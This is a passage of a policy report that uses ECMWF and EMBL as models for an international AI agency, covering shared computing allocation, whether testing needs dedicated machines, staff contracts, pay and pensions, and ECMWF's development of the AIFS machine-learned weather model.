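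To get access, a user describes the project to the national computing representative, who decides whether to approve it. The cloud had served about 110 projects by mid-2024. According to Varela's *Overview of Computing Services* (2025), ECMWF's half has 32 GPUs and 5,632 processor cores, about half a percent of the supercomputer's total cores. EUMETSAT's half has 3,830 cores, and an outside provider hosts it.

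In March 2020 an earthquake badly damaged the building that housed the Croatian weather service's computers. Within days, and without preparation, the service had a backup running on the cloud. When it moved to new premises in 2021, this backup and ECMWF's supercomputer kept its forecasts going. For small member states, such help may be a better reason to pay for a shared facility than a few more hours of research time.

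But users now rely on the cloud for more than experiments. At a recent workshop they asked for round-the-clock availability and clearer responsibility for keeping services running, according to the European Weather Cloud. They probably want clearer responsibility because two organisations run the cloud and a project may use both halves.

ECMWF has also used a commercial cloud provider, CloudFerro, which says it ran a pay-per-use cloud for the centre's Copernicus data and moved it to Bologna in June 2022. ECMWF could therefore rent a cloud service without sending the data to a distant building.

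ECMWF buys servers for its own clouds and storage and expects them to last at least seven years. Its *Framework for Procurement of Server Hardware and Support Services* (2025) describes a quicker procedure than the one for supercomputers. The centre planned to approve five to ten suppliers, agree general terms with them for four years, and hold a short competition among them for each order. It expected to spend about €7 million over the four years, and normally allows six weeks from an order to working equipment. An AI agency could buy the machines for its test environments this way, although six weeks would be optimistic for scarce AI chips.

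### How members divide their quarter

ECMWF's *Guidelines on Distribution of Computer Resources* (2025) reserve at least 25% of the supercomputer's time for member states. Up to 10% of the members' time can go to research projects that the Council approves, which were known until recently as Special Projects. ECMWF divides 35% of the rest equally among the members and 65% in proportion to their contributions. Co-operating states get none of this time, but they and the members together get at least 25% of ECMWF's part of the European Weather Cloud.

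If the members get exactly a quarter of the machine and the research projects take their full tenth of that quarter, 22.5% of the machine is left. The 23 members split 7.9 percentage points of this equally, or 0.34 points each, and divide the other 14.6 according to their contributions. The last column of the table shows how many of the machine's 7,680 main compute nodes each share would keep busy all year.

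| State's share of contributions | Its share of the whole machine | Equivalent in nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.27% | 251 |
| 5% | 1.07% | 82 |
| 1% | 0.49% | 38 |
| 0.1% | 0.36% | 27 |

The largest payer in this example contributes 200 times as much as the smallest but gets only nine times as much computing. The equal part probably helps ECMWF win votes for new machines, because the double majority counts states as well as contributions. A small state might otherwise see little reason to back an expensive computer.

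Members pay nothing extra for their computing time. They are supposed to use it evenly over the year, and when the machine is very busy, ECMWF can limit a member to twice its monthly share. Unused time goes back to ECMWF, so a member cannot save it up or sell it.

Researchers from several countries can apply jointly for a Special Project, which ECMWF's rules now call an "EMI R&D project". ECMWF's *Special Project application* explains the procedure for 2025. Applicants had to get the backing of their national weather service by 30 June. ECMWF and its Scientific Advisory Committee then judged the science, and the Council decided in December. The projects could use about 1.6 million node-hours between them, and none could take more than 8% of that. A fifth of the time was reserved for late applications and for projects that used up their allocation.

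ECMWF shared a larger part of its new AI hardware. Of the GPUs it bought for machine learning in 2024, it kept half, gave a quarter to member states for their own work, and reserved another quarter for a joint machine-learning project with them. GPUs were scarce and many national services were only starting to use them, so the joint project ensured that some GPU time went to work that everyone could share.

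About 500 people outside ECMWF use the supercomputer, and the centre also runs some 15 to 17 time-critical jobs for member states, such as regional forecasts. The states increasingly use their computing time for machine learning. ECMWF (2026) says they use the GPUs "extensively" but gives no percentage, so it is hard to judge whether a quarter of the machine is too much or too little.

An AI agency should be careful about copying this formula. For safety research, it would make more sense to give most of the computing time to the best proposals, whereas ECMWF gives only about 2.5% of its machine to projects that compete on scientific merit. A smaller national share could still help members train their own specialists. But national shares would be dangerous on a machine that held a company's secret weights, because every outside user would add to the risk of a leak. The agency would need a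 separate machine for its members.

### EMBL shares data more than machine time

Many users of EMBL's databases at Hinxton download the records they need and analyse them on their own university's computers. EMBL's main sharing problem is therefore keeping the data available to everyone, and dividing a large machine among governments matters less.

Google DeepMind, EMBL's partner on the AlphaFold Database, supplied the computing for it. This allowed EMBL to offer its members the results of a very large computation without having a machine that could do it. According to EMBL, the two organisations have renewed the partnership. But EMBL depends on the company for major new predictions. This is a reasonable risk for a database, because the structures already published remain useful if the partnership ends. An AI testing agency would lose more, because it needs access to each new model.

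### Which uses need a dedicated machine

Training a frontier model is the clearest case for dedicated computing, because one run occupies the whole machine for weeks or months and the agency must be able to protect the resulting weights. A grant of computing time like Destination Earth's would be far too small, since a 2% share of a machine with 10,000 accelerators is only 200 of them. A cloud company could supply enough computing, but the largest ones also develop or sell frontier models, so the agency would depend on a competitor. The agency should control the site whether it buys or leases the chips.

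Safety research needs less computing capacity. Scientists can study publicly available models on borrowed machines and wait a few days for results. EuroHPC has a fast lane for industrial AI projects that offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours within four working days. That is about 70 GPUs for a month, enough for many small experiments. Researchers need a dedicated machine to study a company's secret weights, unless the company lets them work on its premises.

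For verification, inspectors need only a small, well-protected system to store and analyse data centres' reports. No member under inspection should be able to read the data or switch the system off. A commercial cloud would therefore be a poor choice if the provider or its home government were subject to inspection. To check a declared training run, inspectors might also repeat a short part of it and compare the results. They could do this on the original chips, under supervision, so the agency would not need to buy every type of chip it might inspect.

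Testing is the hardest case, because companies' own systems may be enough. Government AI institutes, including the British one, and private evaluators already test models through access that developers give them, mostly under voluntary agreements. There are good reasons to continue this way:

- The company already has machines that can run the model, and the agency might need months to obtain suitable ones.
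- The weights stay where they are, so there is no second copy to steal.
- Evaluators can start as soon as a new model is ready, without first adapting it to other hardware.
- The agency can spend its money on specialists and better tests.

The company controls the conditions of the test. It might limit the number of queries, give evaluators too little time or withdraw access after a critical report. It could also read the questions and train later models on them. The evaluators cannot easily prove that the model they tested is the one the company later sells.

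A treaty could solve some of these problems without a supercomputer. It could give the agency a legal right to access models, with a minimum amount of time and number of queries, and forbid companies from keeping or using its questions. After a model's release, the agency could buy access through ordinary customer accounts, repeat some of the tests and look for differences too large to be chance. If evaluators needed to examine a model's inner workings, they could do so at the company's site, on machines that the company could not monitor during the test.

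The agency would still need some computers of its own. When evaluators test whether a model can break into a network, for example, the model can run at the company while the simulated network runs at the agency. The agency would also have to store its secret test questions and analyse the answers. A private cloud on the scale of the European Weather Cloud might be enough to start with, and the agency could set one up much faster than it could build a supercomputer.

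Whether the agency should later buy a large machine for testing depends mainly on how much its members trust the companies and their home governments. If a company has a legal duty to cooperate and its government enforces it, testing on the company's systems is cheaper and probably safer. If members fear that the government would protect its own company, they will want to run the tests on a machine that neither controls. But such a machine is of little use without the model's weights, and a government that would block access to a company's systems is unlikely to let the weights leave the country. The founders should therefore secure a right of access to the models before buying a large machine.

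## Recruiting and keeping scientists and engineers

ECMWF and EMBL both plan for many of their scientists to leave. A scientist at ECMWF normally stays for no more than nine years, and EMBL sets the same limit for the heads of its research groups. This suits organisations that take people from weather services and universities and expect them to go back. Such limits would be harder for an AI agency, because many of its former staff would go to the companies whose models they had tested.

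### Contracts and posts at ECMWF

ECMWF hires people either for its core activities or for projects, such as the EU programmes, on terms set out in the *Staff Regulations of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts* (2023). Core staff start on a renewable contract of two to five years. A project contract initially lasts as long as the project, up to five years, and renewal depends on the project continuing and still having money.

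Fixed-term contracts at ECMWF are "normally not renewed beyond a total of nine years of service". But after five years, engineers, analysts, accountants and other support staff can get a contract with no end date, which scientists and managers get only in exceptional cases. So ECMWF can keep the people who run its computers for a whole career, while most of its researchers are expected to leave.

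The Council adopted this policy in November 1985, intending the centre to recruit scientists on leave from public services, preferably the national weather services. The nine-year limit was not much of a threat to these scientists, but it is a bigger one to a machine-learning specialist who comes straight from a doctorate or a company and has no job to return to.

ECMWF must tell core staff in writing, nine months before their contract ends, whether it intends to offer another. If a new contract would take them past five years of service, a board of directors reviews the case, and a staff representative can record the staff's view. The nine-month rule does not apply to project staff.

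The Council also fixes the number of core posts in a table attached to each year's budget. Under the financial rules of ECMWF (2026), this table is an "obligatory limit" on promotions as well as appointments. So even if ECMWF has the money to promote an engineer who has an offer from elsewhere, it may be unable to because no higher post is free. The Council can allow some posts to be held by two people at once, which would help when a newcomer needs to learn from a predecessor.

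ECMWF normally hires only citizens of its 35 member and co-operating states, which excludes Americans, Canadians, Indians and Chinese. It can make exceptions up to grade A4 when there is a strong need, but must inform the Council each time. EMBL has no nationality rule for group leaders, and 631 of its 1,990 full-time equivalents in 2025, or 32%, came from non-member states. An AI agency with ECMWF's rule would exclude a large share of the world's AI researchers. It could instead apply nationality limits only to posts with access to secret model weights.

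### Pay, tax and allowances

ECMWF is one of the six Co-ordinated Organisations, intergovernmental bodies, including NATO, that set staff pay through a common system. A joint committee recommends changes to the pay scales, and ECMWF's Council adopts them. The Director-General can start an experienced recruit at a higher step or grade, but has no separate scale for skills in short supply.

In March, ECMWF (2026) advertised for a machine-learning scientist at the same pay it offered in July for a scientist to work on ensemble forecasts (ECMWF, 2026). In February, it had advertised for a senior contract manager at a starting salary 23% higher (ECMWF, 2026).

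| Post advertised in 2026 | Grade | Basic salary in Reading | Basic salary in Bonn | First contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble forecasting scientist | A2 | £76,384 | €91,754 | Core, four years |
| Machine-learning scientist | A2 | £76,384 | €91,754 | Project, four years |
| Senior contract management specialist | A3 | £94,251 | €113,224 | Project, until September 2028 |

Computing engineers are on the same pay scale, so one who joined at grade A2 or A3 would start at about the same salary as others in that grade.

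These salaries are net of ECMWF's internal tax, and staff pay no national income tax. At current British rates of income tax and national insurance, a company would have to pay roughly £120,000 to match the A2 salary of £76,384, and about £155,000 to match the A3 salary. ECMWF staff contribute 12.9% of basic salary to their pensions and about 1.4% to health insurance, which leaves the A2 scientist with about £65,400.

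ECMWF pays foreign recruits more. Its *Employment conditions and benefits for staff appointed to the Centre's core activities* describes an expatriation allowance of 10% of basic salary for the first five years, or about £7,600 a year for the A2 scientist. The allowance then falls by two percentage points a year and reaches zero in the tenth year. The centre also pays 70% of these employees' school costs, up to a ceiling, and £280.52 a month for each dependent child. Someone with a family may find this package quite generous, but it is less useful to a single researcher of 28.

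Frontier AI companies pay experienced researchers far more, often partly in shares. An offer of £300,000 in London, for example, would be almost four times the A2 salary before tax, but about £171,000 after tax, or a little over twice as much. The tax exemption therefore closes a good part of the gap, though not enough to attract someone who cares mainly about money.

The scale's ceiling is a bigger problem. According to ECMWF's accounts, the Director-General and the other directors received an average of about £244,000 each in 2024. An agency on the same scale could not match the £300,000 offer without paying a researcher more than its directors. It would probably also have to make recruits sell their shares in any company it tested, and they might lose shares they had not yet fully earned.

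An AI agency should therefore stay out of the common pay system, or at least negotiate an exception for a limited number of posts. An agency that spends most of its money on chips would save very little by underpaying its specialists. Paying 40 of them £150,000 a year more than the scale allows would cost £6 million a year, which is nearly a tenth of what ECMWF's states contribute but a tiny part of the €10 billion or more a year in the CERN for AI plan.

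### EMBL's nine-year limit

EMBL's group leaders, who each run a small research team, are mostly in their first independent job. EMBL's *Group leader recruitment* describes an initial contract of five years. If the Scientific Advisory Committee reviews the group leader's work favourably, EMBL can extend the contract, up to a total of nine years as a staff member. Years as a PhD student or postdoc probably do not count towards the nine, because EMBL lists both groups separately from its staff members.

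The limit also applies to at least some office jobs. Science|Business' *EMBL is seeking an International Relations Officer* advertises one with the same nine-year maximum for fixed-term contracts. But some people stayed much longer, at least in the past. Miller and Hadley (2017), in *Alumni Impact Report 2017*, quote a personal assistant who worked in Heidelberg from 1974 to 1998.

EMBL (2022) gives "dynamic turnover" as one reason for its success. New group leaders bring new subjects and methods, and because most of them lead small teams, they have good reason to work together and share equipment. The limit on how long staff can stay also lets EMBL end a line of research without dismissing anyone.

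*The benefits of the "EMBL group leader model"* (2020), by the Nordic EMBL Partnership for Molecular Medicine, is the fullest defence of the system and comes from four Nordic institutes that copied it. It argues that universities can offer young scientists unusually good conditions because they commit to a research programme and not to a lifelong job. It also stresses that the host keeps control of its future commitments. The partnership was promoting its own model, and the only disadvantage it mentions is a looser connection with teaching. It does not discuss group leaders who have to look for a new job in year seven, or projects that need twelve years.

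One of the partnership's own examples, Emmanuelle Charpentier, also shows that an institute can make a very good appointment and still lose the scientist. She was a group leader at the institute in Umeå when she did her work on the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9, but she had moved to Germany by the time she won the Nobel Prize.

EMBL makes up for the short career with resources. A new group leader gets money for a technician, on average two PhD students and a year of a postdoc, so a team of four or five can work without an outside grant. EMBL also provides laboratory space and shared equipment, and charges nothing for overheads. Group leaders decide whether to patent an invention, and they share in the proceeds.

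An AI agency could similarly offer researchers computing time and access to models. A researcher at one AI company can normally examine only that company's models closely, while the agency's researchers might be able to compare several. Some people would take a large pay cut for that. The agency can promise this access only if its treaty gives it a secure right to it.

### Where EMBL's people go

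The best evidence on careers after EMBL concerns trainees, who were expected to leave. *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL* (Lu, Velten and colleagues, 2023) used online CVs and other public information to trace 2,284 people who finished a PhD or postdoc there between 1997 and 2020.

| Career in 2021 | Share |
|---|---|
| Leading an academic research group | 27.8% |
| Other academic research, teaching or services | 16.8% |
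| Another postdoc | 10.7% |
| Science-related work outside research | 15.3% |
| Research in industry | 14.5% |
| Work unrelated to science | 4.0% |
| Unknown | 10.9% |

More than half of those who had left were still in academia. About 80% of those whose current job the team could identify were in Europe, and only 11% had gone to the United States. The member states therefore get much of the benefit even after people leave.

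People who left EMBL recently were less likely than earlier leavers to become group leaders at the same stage of their careers, and more likely to go into industry research. Lu and colleagues found similar proportions of group leaders among PhD graduates of Stanford and several other universities, so the cause is probably a shortage of academic jobs rather than something specific to EMBL. The share going into data science, analytics and software rose from 2% of those who left in 1997–2004 to 4% of those who left in 2013–2020.

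The evidence on former staff is older and weaker. In 2015 EMBL surveyed the 3,684 members of its alumni association, and a third replied. Miller and Hadley report that 33% of former technical staff worked in industry, compared with 16% of former scientific staff. The technical group included engineers and bioinformaticians, the staff most like those an AI agency would need. But it made up only 8% of the replies, or about 100 people. Alumni who join an association and answer its surveys may also be those who stayed closest to academic science.

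Most of the respondents in industry worked for pharmaceutical or biotechnology companies. Neither study counts moves to AI companies separately, so neither shows how strongly AI companies now attract EMBL's staff. EMBL has been running a new alumni survey, which may give a more current picture (EMBL, 2026).

### Planned turnover and unwanted departures

An ordinary turnover rate counts a group leader who leaves EMBL after nine years the same as one who leaves early. EMBL had about 80 group leaders at the time of the career study, so even if all of them stayed for nine years, it should expect to replace around nine a year. If one leaves after four years for a company, however, EMBL loses five years of work it was counting on, and perhaps the team as well.

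An employer that uses fixed-term contracts needs to know how many people leave before their contract ends or turn down a renewal. It should also record how many candidates refuse a job offer, how long posts stay empty and who hires the people it loses. An AI agency should collect these figures from its first year, separately for each profession, because an average that includes accountants and translators could hide a steady loss of machine-learning engineers.

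ECMWF's staff grew by more than half between 2020 and 2025, so it can clearly recruit. It has also been reaching a wider group of candidates, with women receiving 42.5% of its job offers in 2025, up from 29% in 2015. But an organisation can grow while losing its best people, so growth is poor evidence on retention.

Some people also leave unwillingly because the money for their post has run out. One such dispute reached ECMWF's Appeals Board. ECMWF had hired a scientist in September 2022 to work on Destination Earth until 31 May 2024, with money from the project's first phase. In December 2023 the scientist's manager told them that this funding was not available for their post. The project itself was continuing, and ECMWF signed the agreement for its second phase that same month.

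The scientist was warned less than six months before the contract was due to end, while core staff get nine months' warning. The scientist appealed in June 2025, and by mid-September the two sides had submitted a total of 143 annexes. One case cannot show how common such disputes are. ECMWF had one internal staff appeal pending at the end of 2024, when it employed 529 people, but many employees who lose a post probably never appeal.

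According to EMBL's *How to deal with problems* (2020), employees appeal to the Director General, who decides after an advisory board makes a recommendation. ECMWF's Appeals Board decides cases itself, which is the better model for an AI agency. The agency's testers might have to report results that embarrass a member state or the director, and they need to know that someone else will decide their appeal if their contracts are not renewed.

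Both organisations have also changed leaders recently. At the end of 2025, Florence Rabier retired as ECMWF's Director-General and Andy Brown finished as Director of Research. Florian Pappenberger succeeded Rabier in January 2026 after a planned handover.

EMBL's change of leadership was much less orderly, with four leaders in about a year. Edith Heard left in 2025 after six years as Director General to run the Francis Crick Institute in London, which had borrowed EMBL's idea of limited terms for group leaders. Peer Bork was interim head for nine months, until his death. Birney writes in *A time of transitions and continued discovery* that he then took over until March 2026, when Anthony Hyman arrived. The heads of EMBL's Hamburg site and its data institute, Matthias Wilmanns and Rolf Apweiler, also retired.

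None of these leaders is known to have left for a technology company. But Heard's move shows that prestigious research institutes compete for the same few people even when none of them offers AI-industry salaries. An AI agency should have a deputy who can take over at once, since a gap of several months could delay decisions about a dangerous model.

### What Bonn and Bologna did to staffing

By 2025, 47% of ECMWF's staff worked in Bonn or Bologna. In 2020, before either site was in use, almost all of the centre's roughly 365 employees must have worked in Reading. Reading now has 305 employees, so its staff has probably shrunk by around 60, while the centre's total has grown by more than 200.

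ECMWF counted about 180 people in Bonn in early 2025. If that number is comparable with the 222 for Bonn in its annual report, Bonn accounted for about 42 of the 49 staff ECMWF added between the end of 2024 and 2025.

A second large site lets ECMWF offer candidates a choice of location. The two A2 scientist jobs in the table above can be based in either Reading or Bonn, as can the contract manager job. This probably helps to recruit people whose partners also need work, or who do not want to leave the EU. ECMWF normally requires staff to work on its premises, partly because its legal immunities apply there, so it cannot simply let a candidate work from home in another country.

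ECMWF's growth in Bonn is less secure than it looks. In February, 17 days after the Commission confirmed the third phase of Destination Earth, ECMWF (2026) advertised for a scientist there on a two-year contract ending on 31 May 2028. The contract manager's first contract ends in September 2028, also in the year when the EU must renew Copernicus and Destination Earth. Staff with other offers may start leaving before the Commission decides, and they are likely to be the ones ECMWF most wants to keep.

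For this reason an AI agency should not rely on project money to employ its most important specialists. It could hire them on core contracts and charge part of their time to outside projects. If a project ended, the agency would have to pay for that time itself, but it would keep the specialists.

### The bill for secure employment

At the end of 2024, ECMWF owed its present and former staff £347.6 million in future pensions and medical cover. It had set aside £110.5 million, which left a gap of £237.1 million, nearly four times what its member states contributed that year. The member states guarantee the whole sum.

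The gap exists mostly because for decades ECMWF paid pensions out of each year's budget, as many public employers in Europe do, and saved nothing in advance. Since 2011 it has set aside the full cost of the pension rights that staff earn each year, plus an extra amount to reduce the old debt. In 2024 it paid £20.4 million into the pension accounts and staff paid in £5.7 million, while pensioners received £9.6 million.

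These are defined-benefit pensions: ECMWF promises an income based on salary and years of service, regardless of how its investments perform. To value these promises, actuaries estimate the future payments and convert them into today's money using a discount rate. A pension payment of £100 due in 20 years counts as £34 today at a rate of 5.5%, but as £41 at 4.5%.

The valuation can therefore change a lot without anyone earning or losing a pension. In 2024, a higher discount rate cut the liability by about £71 million, which is why the total fell from £382.1 million the year before even though ECMWF had more staff. But ECMWF estimates that one extra percentage point of inflation would add about £71 million to the liability, more than the states contribute in a year.

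The pension and medical rights that ECMWF staff earned in 2024 cost £21.8 million, or about £44,000 for each of the average of 500 people it employed. Staff contributions covered about a quarter of that cost. Comparing salaries alone therefore understates what the centre spends to employ someone.

ECMWF's pension does not always help it keep the people it wants. Employees qualify after ten years of service, and those who leave earlier get a leaving allowance instead. A scientist who leaves at the normal limit of nine years therefore misses the pension by one year. The pension gives an engineer with a permanent contract a strong reason to stay, but it gives little incentive to a young researcher who expects to leave after five years.

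A new AI agency would start with no pension debt and could avoid building any up. For staff on fixed terms, it could pay a set percentage of salary into an individual account that they take with them, so the members would owe nothing after the employee left. For permanent staff, it could promise an ECMWF-style pension if it set aside the full cost from the first year. Setting aside the full cost matters more for an agency with few members, because each would have to cover a larger share of any shortfall.

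### Rotation, permanent staff or secondment

Replacing people takes work even when nobody leaves early. The next table shows this for an agency with 200 technical staff, assuming everyone serves a full term and each new hire needs six months to learn the job.

| Length of service | New recruits needed each year | Share of working time spent learning the job |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 100 | 25% |
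| 5 years | 40 | 10% |
| 9 years | 22 | 6% |
| 30 years | 7 | 2% |

Rotation is most useful in research. AI methods change quickly, and an expert may know much less about the newest models ten years after being hired. New hires bring current knowledge, and those who leave can spread the agency's methods elsewhere. EMBL's record suggests that good scientists will accept a limited term if they get independence and resources.

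The record is less encouraging for a testing agency, because EMBL does not inspect the universities and drug companies that hire its former scientists. A tester whose contract ends next year might hesitate to write a damaging report about a likely employer. Other companies may suspect bias even if the tester is honest. The agency would also teach people how its secret tests work shortly before they joined the companies that had to pass them.

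The agency could require a waiting period before former testers join a company they have tested. It should pay them during that time, since few could afford to go without an income. Six months on ECMWF's A2 salary would cost about £38,000 per person. Even with pay, the rule would put some candidates off.

ECMWF's conflict-of-interest rules are a starting point, but they would be too weak for an AI agency. ECMWF staff may not accept benefits that conflict with their duties, and they need permission to take a second job. However, they can assume they have permission if the Director-General has not refused within three months. An AI agency should instead treat an unanswered request as refused.

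Permanent staff are the better choice for running the machines, guarding model weights and inspecting data centres. These jobs depend on experience with a particular system, and every departure creates a security risk. Permanent inspectors also have less reason to please a future employer. But their skills can become outdated, and immunity from national courts doesn't make it easier to dismiss someone fairly. The agency would have to pay for regular retraining, and could occasionally let its engineers spend a few months at a national institute or university.

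In a secondment, another organisation lends the agency an employee and expects them back. This is the fastest way to start, because national AI safety institutes already employ people who know how to test models. ECMWF's preference for scientists on leave from weather services works similarly. The centre also hosts fellows from other organisations and, under its *Employment conditions and benefits for staff recruited on category STF-SP*, agrees a fixed payment for them with the sponsor. Small member states could use secondments to train specialists they could not train at home.

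The main objection to secondment is divided loyalty. ECMWF forbids its staff to take instructions from any government, but a government will decide on a secondee's next promotion. That hardly matters in weather forecasting, but it would matter a great deal for an inspector checking a data centre in their own country, or a company engineer helping to test a competitor's model. Secondees should therefore not judge their own government or employer, or hold the keys to secret model weights.

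An AI agency could not rely on any one of these arrangements for all its staff. A safety laboratory could rotate most of its staff, hiring them for five years with a possible extension of four, and keep a small permanent team to run its computers. A testing or verification agency should make most of its testers and inspectors permanent after a trial period, and hire researchers for limited terms to design new tests. Secondees could fill perhaps half the posts in the first two years, but the agency should replace most of them with its own staff before its findings have legal consequences.

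Frontier training would be the hardest work to staff. It needs the engineers AI companies compete for most, and losing a few of them in the middle of a run could waste months of work on a very expensive machine. Neither ECMWF's pay scale nor EMBL's nine-year limit was designed for this problem. The agency would need to pay a small group close to market rates, give them contracts that last until a run is finished, and offer a bonus to those who stay to the end.

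## Keeping up when companies move first: weather forecasting and protein structure

In 2022 companies caught up with ECMWF at its main job of forecasting the weather up to two weeks ahead. The companies had trained their models on ECMWF's own archive, and the models could produce a ten-day forecast in minutes on a single chip. ECMWF responded by building a model of the same kind, which it put into service in February 2025. EMBL was similarly surprised in 2020, when Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of proteins far better than any earlier method. EMBL agreed to publish the company's results instead of building a rival.

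### How companies overtook the weather centre

ECMWF had the idea of replacing a whole medium-range forecasting model with a neural network before the companies did. According to ECMWF's *Machine learning for numerical weather prediction*, its scientists wrote the first paper on this in 2018. But weather centres treated such models as a way to try out new methods, and ECMWF mostly used machine learning to speed up or correct parts of its physics-based model.

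Outsiders took the idea more seriously. In February 2022 Ryan Keisler, working independently, released a learned model that beat the main American global model. NVIDIA released a more detailed one a week later. In November Huawei reported that its Pangu-Weather beat ECMWF's physics-based model on most variables, and in December Google DeepMind reported the same for GraphCast.

AI World's *The forecasting problem AI has solved, and the one it hasn't* (2026) puts GraphCast ahead on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length, while ECMWF gives a figure of over 99%. The higher figure leaves out the stratosphere, where GraphCast was weaker. Conditions there matter less to people on the ground.

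These models contain no equations for wind or heat. AIFS, which ECMWF later built on the same principle, is a good example because Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS*, describe it in detail. It makes a forecast in four steps:

1. The model receives the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, at 542,080 points around the globe and 13 heights.
2. An encoder condenses this onto a coarser grid of 40,320 points.
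3. Sixteen layers of the network pass information between nearby points, so that a storm to the west can affect the pressure further east.
4. A decoder turns the result back into weather on the fine grid, six hours later.

The model then runs again on its own output, and after 40 rounds it has a ten-day forecast. ECMWF's physics-based model calculates the weather at 137 heights and moves forward only nine minutes at a time, so it needs 1,600 rounds. That is why it takes around 50 nodes for half an hour, while a learned model needs one GPU for a couple of minutes. ECMWF estimates that a learned model uses roughly 1,000 times less energy.

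Developers train such a model by having it predict the weather six hours ahead from thousands of past dates, comparing each prediction with the archive, and adjusting the network to reduce the error. Later they have it predict up to three days ahead by feeding its own predictions back in, so that it learns to keep small errors from growing.

### Why the companies needed ERA5

Developers trained all the leading models on ERA5, ECMWF's record of past weather. To produce this record, called a reanalysis, ECMWF ran decades of old observations through a single version of its physics-based model, the one in use in 2016. The physics fills the gaps between weather stations, and using a single version prevents changes in software from looking like changes in the weather. Most developers train on about 40 years of the data. The EU paid for ERA5 through Copernicus, and anyone can download it for free.

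No company had anything comparable, so much of the learned models' skill came from the physics-based model they outperformed. The learned models also depended on weather centres every day, because they needed an estimate of the current atmosphere to start a forecast.

ECMWF has kept investing in the archive. In 2026 it released a version of ERA5 prepared for training (ECMWF, *Newsletter No. 187*, 2026). It expects the first data from ERA5's successor, ERA6, towards the end of 2027 (ECMWF, *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

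### Were the comparisons fair?

The usual score was the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so a learned model can often score better with a vague forecast. Suppose 20 millimetres of rain will fall on one of two towns, with equal probability. A forecaster who picks a town is either exactly right or wrong by 20 millimetres in both places, so the average squared error is 200. A forecast of 10 millimetres for each town is certain to be wrong, but its squared error is 100. Models trained on this score tend to blur storms in the same way, especially several days ahead.

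ECMWF's scientists had a second doubt, because the companies had tested their models on starting conditions from ERA5, which include fresher observations than a real forecast would have had. So in early 2023, ECMWF became the first weather centre to run the companies' models in real time, from the same starting conditions as its own forecast. It made the charts public. Blurring and fresher data explained some of the models' advantage, but most of the results held up.

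This test was probably the most useful thing ECMWF did that year. It cost little because the developers had released their models, and it gave the Council solid evidence before any funding decision.

### ECMWF's answer

The Council took £8.365 million from the 2022 surplus for a four-year machine-learning project. That is about £2.1 million a year, or 3% of member states' contributions at the time. ECMWF plans to continue the work afterwards by moving resources within its ordinary budget.

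The project's three parts were adding machine learning to the physics-based model, building a learned model to replace the forecasting step, and trying to forecast directly from observations. ECMWF based much of its first AIFS on the published designs of Keisler and Google DeepMind, and had it running within months.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | The four-year project starts |
| October 2023 | First experimental AIFS, with a grid spacing of about 110 km |
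| February 2024 | Grid spacing reduced to 31 km |
| 25 February 2025 | AIFS Single, which makes one forecast at a time, enters service |
| 1 July 2025 | AIFS ENS, an ensemble of 51 forecasts, enters service |
| 12 May 2026 | Version 2 of both, with forecasts of waves and snow cover |

The first operational AIFS came 26 months after the release of GraphCast, but ECMWF had matched the company's model well before then. When Lang and colleagues compared the two on forecasts for 2022, the difference was much smaller than the gap between AIFS and the physics-based model. ECMWF spent much of the remaining time making AIFS dependable.

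Early versions of AIFS, for example, sometimes predicted negative rainfall, or more rain from thunderstorms than from all sources together. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a final network layer that corrects this by setting negative values to zero and calculating thunderstorm rain as a fraction of the total. Because the model is trained with this layer in place, it also gets better at predicting whether it will rain at all.

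For the ensemble, ECMWF had to abandon the score that rewards blurring. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, trained the model on a version of the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = average distance of the forecasts from the outcome − half the average distance between the forecasts

The second average counts every ordered pair of forecasts, including each forecast paired with itself. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 20°C. Two forecasts of 18°C and 22°C are each 2 degrees out, and the second average is also 2, so the score is 2 minus half of 2, which is 1. Two forecasts of 18°C score 2, which is worse. The model therefore scores better if it spreads its forecasts when the weather is uncertain, but spreading them too far raises the first average. Lang and Magnusson write in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that NVIDIA and Google DeepMind have since adopted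 this approach to training, so ideas have moved from ECMWF to companies as well as from companies to ECMWF.

### Anemoi and the member states

ECMWF rewrote the AIFS code as Anemoi, an open-source toolkit that covers everything from preparing data to running forecasts. It develops Anemoi with 12 national weather services (ECMWF, 2026). Norway has used it for Bris, a regional model, and Germany for AICON, a global one. By June 2026, 17 services had joined the wider machine-learning project, including Morocco's and Latvia's.

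Sharing the code let more people work on it without adding ECMWF posts. It also gave national services a reason to support the project, because they could build models with finer detail over their own territory. An AI agency could similarly share software for testing models. National institutes would write and check the tools together, and each could keep its most sensitive questions private.

### What it took to train AIFS

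| Model | Chips | Training time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS in early 2024 | 64 Nvidia A100 | About a week | 10,800 |
| AIFS Single, first operational version | Probably 64 A100 | About three days | 4,600 |
| AIFS ENS | 128 Nvidia H100 | About a week | 21,500 |

The number of chips for AIFS Single is inferred from its training settings. ECMWF trained that model on EuroHPC's Leonardo, so it did not need its own computer for the training. At an assumed price of €3 per GPU-hour, the final run for AIFS ENS would cost about €65,000.

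The whole effort cost much more than these runs, because the scientists tried many designs they later dropped. Salaries probably cost more than chips. Even so, any medium-sized research institute could afford this amount of computing, and it is not clear that a bigger budget would have produced a better model. AIFS ENS has 229 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) gives 57 million for GenCast, a Google DeepMind ensemble model, and 711 million for NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3.

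### What AIFS does better, and what still needs physics

ECMWF reports that AIFS typically reduces errors by 5–15% compared with the physics-based model at most heights and forecast lengths. The largest gains are 20–25%. AIFS also predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better, though it underestimates their strength.

The gains do not extend to wind near the ground. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared the two ensembles' wind forecasts with measurements at weather stations and found that AIFS scored 4.6% worse a day ahead and 3.7% worse ten days ahead. After statistical corrections for local conditions, which many users apply anyway, the difference at more than 70% of the stations was too small to be significant.

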